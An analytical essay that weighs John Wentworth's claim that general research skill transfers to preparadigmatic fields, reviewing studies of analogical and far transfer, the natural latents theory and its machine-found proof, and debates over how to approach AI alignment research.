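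This is a retreat from short courses, but not from the *Study Guide*, which always required years. It also means relying on selection again, since universities have already done the training. If Wentworth is right about physicists, their skill carries into a new field. But they acquired it by studying one mature science in depth, with a paradigm, which is not the education he had recommended. Physics departments also admit people who are already unusually good at mathematics, so his observation can't show how much of their skill came from studying physics. One reviewer thought he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, and another dismissed "recruit smarter people" as a solution without insight.

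Other people in the community kept working on the missing test. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) describes an attempt to practise solving confusing problems until the improvement was demonstrable. The method was to work through difficult exercises with clear-cut answers from many domains, review each attempt for possible improvements, and then look for exercises that gave better feedback. Clear-cut answers at least show when an attempt has failed, but they don't show whether someone who improves at these exercises also improves at problems without known answers.

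*Thinkhaven* (2026), which links to Wentworth's post, proposes a month-long programme for learning to think new and useful thoughts. Participants would publish a 500-word research journal entry every day, with at least one new question in each, and a 2,500-word essay every two weeks. One kind of mentor would work in Wentworth's style, asking what makes a problem hard and where the bottleneck is. Nobody has run the programme, but its author tried the format alone for a week and found that a weekly essay was too much and that the journal went better with a fixed set of prompts.

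A reader asked whether the skill would last or whether people would just have more ideas during the month. The author was confident that people can learn it but unsure how much they would keep after 30 days, and expected them to lose it if they had no reason to continue in their ordinary lives. The journal would record the questions participants produced but wouldn't measure whether they had become better at answering hard ones.

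In later comments on the argument for training, one reader had the impression that nearly everyone who had tried to work out how to train people had met with mixed success and given up. The same reader suggested randomised trials with tests at several later dates. Another concluded that training works but takes ten times more investment than it seems it should. No such trial has appeared, so the best evidence on whether general skill carries between fields comes from the studies below, none of which tests Wentworth's training.

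### Do people notice that a known idea applies?

Psychologists have studied the step Wentworth considers hardest, which is noticing without a prompt that a technique applies. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had just read about a general who captures a fortress by dividing his army among several roads. Many of them didn't use the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help, after which most found the solution.

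The experiment supports Wentworth's claim that knowing an idea and recognising a use for it are different abilities. Gick and Holyoak's follow-up, *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), also supports his advice to try each technique on many different kinds of problems. People who compared two different stories with the same idea were more likely to apply it unprompted than people who had read only one. Those who compared two stories seem to have grasped the general idea of weak forces converging from several sides.

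But the same results show that ideas carry over poorly without a hint. Participants missed an analogy they had read minutes earlier, and a specialist in unsolved problems would have to recall one from a course taken years ago. The experimenters could give a hint because they knew the story contained the solution. Nobody can do that for an open problem, and most of the analogies that come to mind will be useless.

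### Does practice make people better in general?

Wentworth hopes that working on hard problems also builds habits, such as guessing the result of a long calculation before starting it, that help with any other hard problem. The closest research concerns far transfer, which is improvement on tasks quite unlike the ones practised. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a review of training for athletes, describes a typical case in which people practise working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Researchers then test whether they have improved at related memory tasks (near transfer) and at reasoning or language (far transfer).

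Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of many studies on whether chess lessons, music lessons or working-memory training improve children's cognitive and academic skills. The average effects were small to moderate, but smaller in the better-designed studies, such as those in which the control group also did an engaging activity. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, concluded from more recent meta-analyses that the overall effect of far transfer is null, with little or no real difference between kinds of training.

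This counts against the idea that a month on the Collatz conjecture strengthens some general faculty for research. It has much less bearing on the technical half of Wentworth's advice, because a student who learns linear algebra can apply it to markets, card games and neural networks without becoming cleverer. Most of the studies also concern children or basic mental capacities, and none follows adults through several years of technical study. But weak studies made chess and music look more useful than they were, and the same could be true of Wentworth's trials, which were even weaker because they had no control group.

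### Do outsiders and generalists do better?

In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), the management researchers Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani examined who wins when companies post research problems online for anyone to solve. Solvers were more likely to win the further their expertise was from the problem's field. This is good evidence for Wentworth's point about fusion, that a newcomer with different tools can have an advantage over one more person with the usual training.

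The study is weaker evidence for Wentworth's main claim. An outsider could be a deep specialist in another field whose existing knowledge happened to suit the problem. One chemist solving one problem in biology doesn't show that the chemist could also solve problems in physics and economics. The study arguably favours selection, since the companies got their solutions by showing each problem to many people and letting the right one come forward. They could also state their problems precisely and recognise a solution when it arrived, which is often impossible in a field without a paradigm.

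Florenta Teodoridis, Michaël Bikard and Keyvan Vakili compared generalists with specialists more directly in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019). When the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly gained access to much Soviet work. That work was far ahead in some areas of theoretical mathematics, and those areas began to change quickly. Generalists did better in the slower areas, where they could bring in ideas from other areas, but specialists gained the advantage in the faster ones because they knew enough to use the new results.

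This gives Wentworth's argument conditional support. Breadth should help most on a problem where progress has stalled, which fits his picture of specialists who have run out of ideas. It should help less where new results arrive every month, and neural network research, which is on his list of things we don't understand, moves very fast. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof even when their subject is changing. Researchers in a preparadigmatic field have no such standard to help them tell which new results are worth learning.

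## Does the argument support agent-foundations research on AI alignment?

Wentworth first applied his argument to alignment two months after the original post, when he announced an apprenticeship. In *The Apprentice Experiment* he restated it in Kuhn's terms, writing that preparadigmatic research is similar across fields in a way that research within a paradigm is not. He also claimed that specialised knowledge is never the rate-limiting step on such problems. Again, this covers only knowledge that somebody already has. He hoped for an institute whose members would work on ageing, fusion and the design of organisms as well as alignment.

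His guide *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (November 2021) turned this into career advice. He wrote that alignment is largely a problem that hasn't happened yet, involving technology nobody has invented, and that researchers lack even the right frames for thinking about it. He therefore thought the field needed people who weren't committed to the strategies of its senior researchers. He advised newcomers to use whatever combination of knowledge they had that others in the field lacked. His own ideas about agency had come from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

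A month later, in the first version of *The Plan*, he wrote that "we're mostly just fundamentally confused about agency and alignment" and made clearing up that confusion his first step. All three applications are Wentworth's own. *Thinkhaven* uses his work to design training and doesn't argue for any particular alignment research.

### The missing premise

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, goals and world-models are, meant to support the alignment of advanced AI. Two relevant premises in the 2021 post are that nobody understands alignment and that problems of that kind call for general skill. Together they support recruiting people with broad technical training and letting them choose their own approach. They do not favor agent foundations in particular, since the same people could look for concepts inside neural networks or design tests for deception.

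Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, once compared how they would judge grant applications. They expected to rank the applications very differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved funding. Two people can therefore agree that the field needs new ideas and still disagree about which ideas are good. To argue from general skill to agent-foundations research, Wentworth needs a third premise, that confusion about agency is the main bottleneck.

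Wentworth gives several reasons for agent-foundations research in *The Plan*. The first is that trial and error works only for people who can recognise an improvement. A company that measures the wrong thing can keep testing versions of its website without becoming profitable, and making gliders fly further won't get anyone to the moon. He thinks alignment researchers can invent measures of alignment, but that improving a system's score on them wouldn't bring researchers much closer to the real goal.

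His second reason is that AI keeps changing. Researchers could train many neural networks, measure how modular each one is, and fit a curve to the results. The curve would probably work until an engineer built something very different. If the researchers knew why training produces modules, they could apply the explanation to the new system. This repeats his argument for gears-level models. He looks for such explanations in bacteria, markets and organisations as well as in AI, because he expects a general theory to be easier to find from more kinds of examples.

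The first reason is stronger, but it only shows that researchers need a better target. They might get one from something much narrower than a theory of agency, such as a reliable way to tell when a model is lying. The second reason depends on how much a bacterium and a future AI system have in common. If they share very little, a theory that covers both will leave out most of what matters about the AI.

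Wentworth also had to explain why earlier work in agent foundations had moved so slowly, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he still considered the best organisation for it. He thought its researchers had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees, when they should have asked how agents work in general. One of their problems concerned agents that build copies of themselves. MIRI's researchers treated it as a question about proof systems that prove things about their successors, while Wentworth saw it as a simple model of evolution that he could check against real organisms. His account explains the slow progress without giving up on theory, but it also implies that capable theorists can spend years on the wrong question, and his own programme runs the same risk.

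### Natural abstractions

Wentworth started his work on agency with abstraction because he kept finding that other questions depended on it. A researcher looking for an agent inside a neural network has to know what counts as a separate part of the network. Designers who want to give an AI a goal involving trees or people have to know whether it has those concepts. Wentworth was applying the method of the 2021 post by looking for a bottleneck that several problems share. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he proposes to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts, find one that would make a good target, and point the AI's own search process at it.

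The main mathematical result so far concerns translation between two agents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent, and their latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

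The answer has two conditions. Under mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy means that either part alone determines the latent, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. An observer can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas. Once they know it, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in a distant chunk.

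The proof is short in the exact case. Bob's latent must satisfy mediation, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once its value is fixed. But $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, so it is a function of his. The converse also holds. Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can work out her latent from either one alone.

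The theorem also covers systems that meet these conditions only approximately, as real systems do. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. Unless the coin is almost fair, the majority in each batch nearly always matches the side the coin favors. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

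The theorem is a real result about a question that had been mostly philosophical, and it uses the mix of physics and probability that Wentworth recommends. But it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into parts, and many systems have no natural latent. It also does not show that honesty or human welfare is as natural a concept as temperature.

### A proof by machine

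Another line of work concerns a weaker, "stochastic" kind of natural latent. Suppose a mirror fogs and a person gets goose pimples below the same temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror would learn nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. Temperature is then a stochastic natural latent. Whether it is cold enough for fog is a stronger, "deterministic" one, because either observation settles it. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too, with an error at most some constant times larger.

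In August 2025, after the problem had held up their other work for months, they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected the result to be the foundation for nearly all their next work on natural latents. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) reports further failed attempts and suggests that an automated theorem prover might succeed within a year or two.

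Finding a valid proof took seven months. In *Redux* (August 2026), Lorell describes spending about a month with frontier language models, which produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This proof gave a constant of 1,771, compared with 9 in the failed proof. Readers using other models soon reduced the constant to 96, and numerical tests suggest the true value is about 2.

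Lorell, who has not gone through the proof carefully, called it unfit for "even impolite human company". In 2021 Wentworth wanted proofs because they show why a result holds, so that a researcher can adapt the reasoning when conditions change. This proof establishes that the conjecture is true but has not yet given anyone that understanding. One of the people improving the constant also doubted that the problem was particularly important compared with much else in the study of natural abstractions.

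### Objections to the theory

The main published critique of natural abstractions dates from March 2023, before most of the work on natural latents. At that time, the theorems mostly described infinite systems or information at infinite distance, while the abstractions people care about are finite. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with this criticism, and the newer theorems handle finite systems and approximation errors.

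A second objection was that the theory accounts for information but not the form it takes. Some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a scrambled message can contain all the information in the original and still be useless to its reader. Likewise, an AI's concepts could in principle determine human ones even if nobody could translate them. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and he still lists representation among the unsolved problems in the 2025 update of *The Plan*.

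The critics also pointed out that the results depend on how one describes the system. For example, if two particles are always both to the left or both to the right of some point, each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. Physicists can just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then only the centre of mass reveals the side. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, so descriptions that keep distant regions separate fit the universe better. The critics weren't convinced, since physicists commonly use the centre of mass.

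The critique's main concern was the lack of experiments. In December 2021 Wentworth hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions within about six months, but there had been no major test by the time the critique appeared. A commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* thought that the theory still generalised from too few examples, and that it treated a particular object and a general concept such as "tree" as the same kind of thing. The commenter also doubted that concepts like love and humour are natural for a mind built differently from ours. This last doubt matters more for alignment than the mathematical objections, because a perfect theory of temperature is little help if the concepts people want an AI to care about are specific to humans.

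### The case for starting with working systems

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed a very different approach in *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022). They argued that AI was advancing quickly and that preparadigmatic research can't employ many researchers. They wanted safety researchers to adopt the working habits of the machine learning community, which is unusually good at solving technical problems, but to avoid research that makes AI more capable. They offered this as a complement to existing approaches.

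The history of computer vision supports them. Researchers shared large sets of labelled photographs, counted errors, and kept the methods that made fewer, without first agreeing on what seeing is. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet misclassified about 15% of the pictures in the main competition, against 26% for the runner-up, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. This fits Kuhn's account, in which a paradigm begins as a concrete achievement that other researchers want to copy. Neural networks are also on Wentworth's list of things we don't understand, yet more people, money and computers have improved them enormously.

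Wentworth's point about gliders is a good reply to this. Vision researchers could trust their measure because anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a dog, but nobody can reliably label an AI's plan as safe if the plan is too complicated to follow. So the disagreement is largely about whether alignment has, or can soon get, an equally trustworthy measure.

Wentworth sees value in engineering. In *The Plan* he says failed attempts to build amplifiers produced the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and he wanted to build a "thermometer of abstraction" that would measure the concepts in any system. But he expects engineers to learn more from such a device than from repeated attempts to align a model. In the 2025 update of *The Plan* he adds that engineering typically works well in exactly the areas that already have solid theory. Steam engines are a counterexample, since engineers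 improved them for about a century before Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics by studying them.

Another complaint is that debate in a preparadigmatic field rewards attacks on other people's frames. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* quotes Kuhn on the quarrels of early writers on optics and treats such discussion as a necessary step towards a paradigm. It also tells newcomers that seeing obvious errors in existing work that a typical LessWrong reader wouldn't notice is a very promising sign, which can easily encourage them to look for faults. Wentworth's remedy is to ask them what the most important problems are and how they will solve them, which at least requires them to propose something as well as criticize.

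### Is alignment still preparadigmatic?

In December 2021, Wentworth expected that within about five years alignment researchers would go from not knowing what to ask to having a general roadmap and tools. He added that by then he might have a workable paradigm that no one else had adopted. The five years are now up, and by his own account the forecast was too optimistic. At the end of 2025, he called natural latents a foothold and described the search for the next one as wide open. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the subject.

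Researchers outside agent foundations have made more visible progress with current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judges that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". But in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans, which nobody has yet had to do. In the same article, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, calls the work so far "easy mode". Machine proofs from the past year suggest that this stage may already be ending in mathematics.

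People disagree about how much today's models reveal about the hard parts of alignment. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that they already provide evidence, because they show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* starts by observing that many people think most safety research misses the hard part but agree less about what the hard part is, which puts them in much the same position as Kuhn's early writers on optics.

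Some researchers outside Wentworth's circle also want more theory. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announce a large non-profit organisation, arguing that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give confidence in advance that superintelligence will be safe. They plan to back several theoretical and experimental approaches, any of which could fail. This supports Wentworth's view that trial and error isn't enough, but not his choice of agency as the bottleneck. One would expect people who don't know where the bottleneck is to back a mix of approaches like this.

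The recent history of natural latents suggests which parts of the subject researchers understand, though one case supports only a tentative inference. Once Wentworth and Lorell had stated their conjecture exactly, and a computer could check any answer, language models proved it. That part of the work has begun to look like the problems Wentworth lists as understood, because more effort, in this case from machines, brought a result. Choosing what to work on still looks preparadigmatic, because nobody can yet say what problem the models should be given next.
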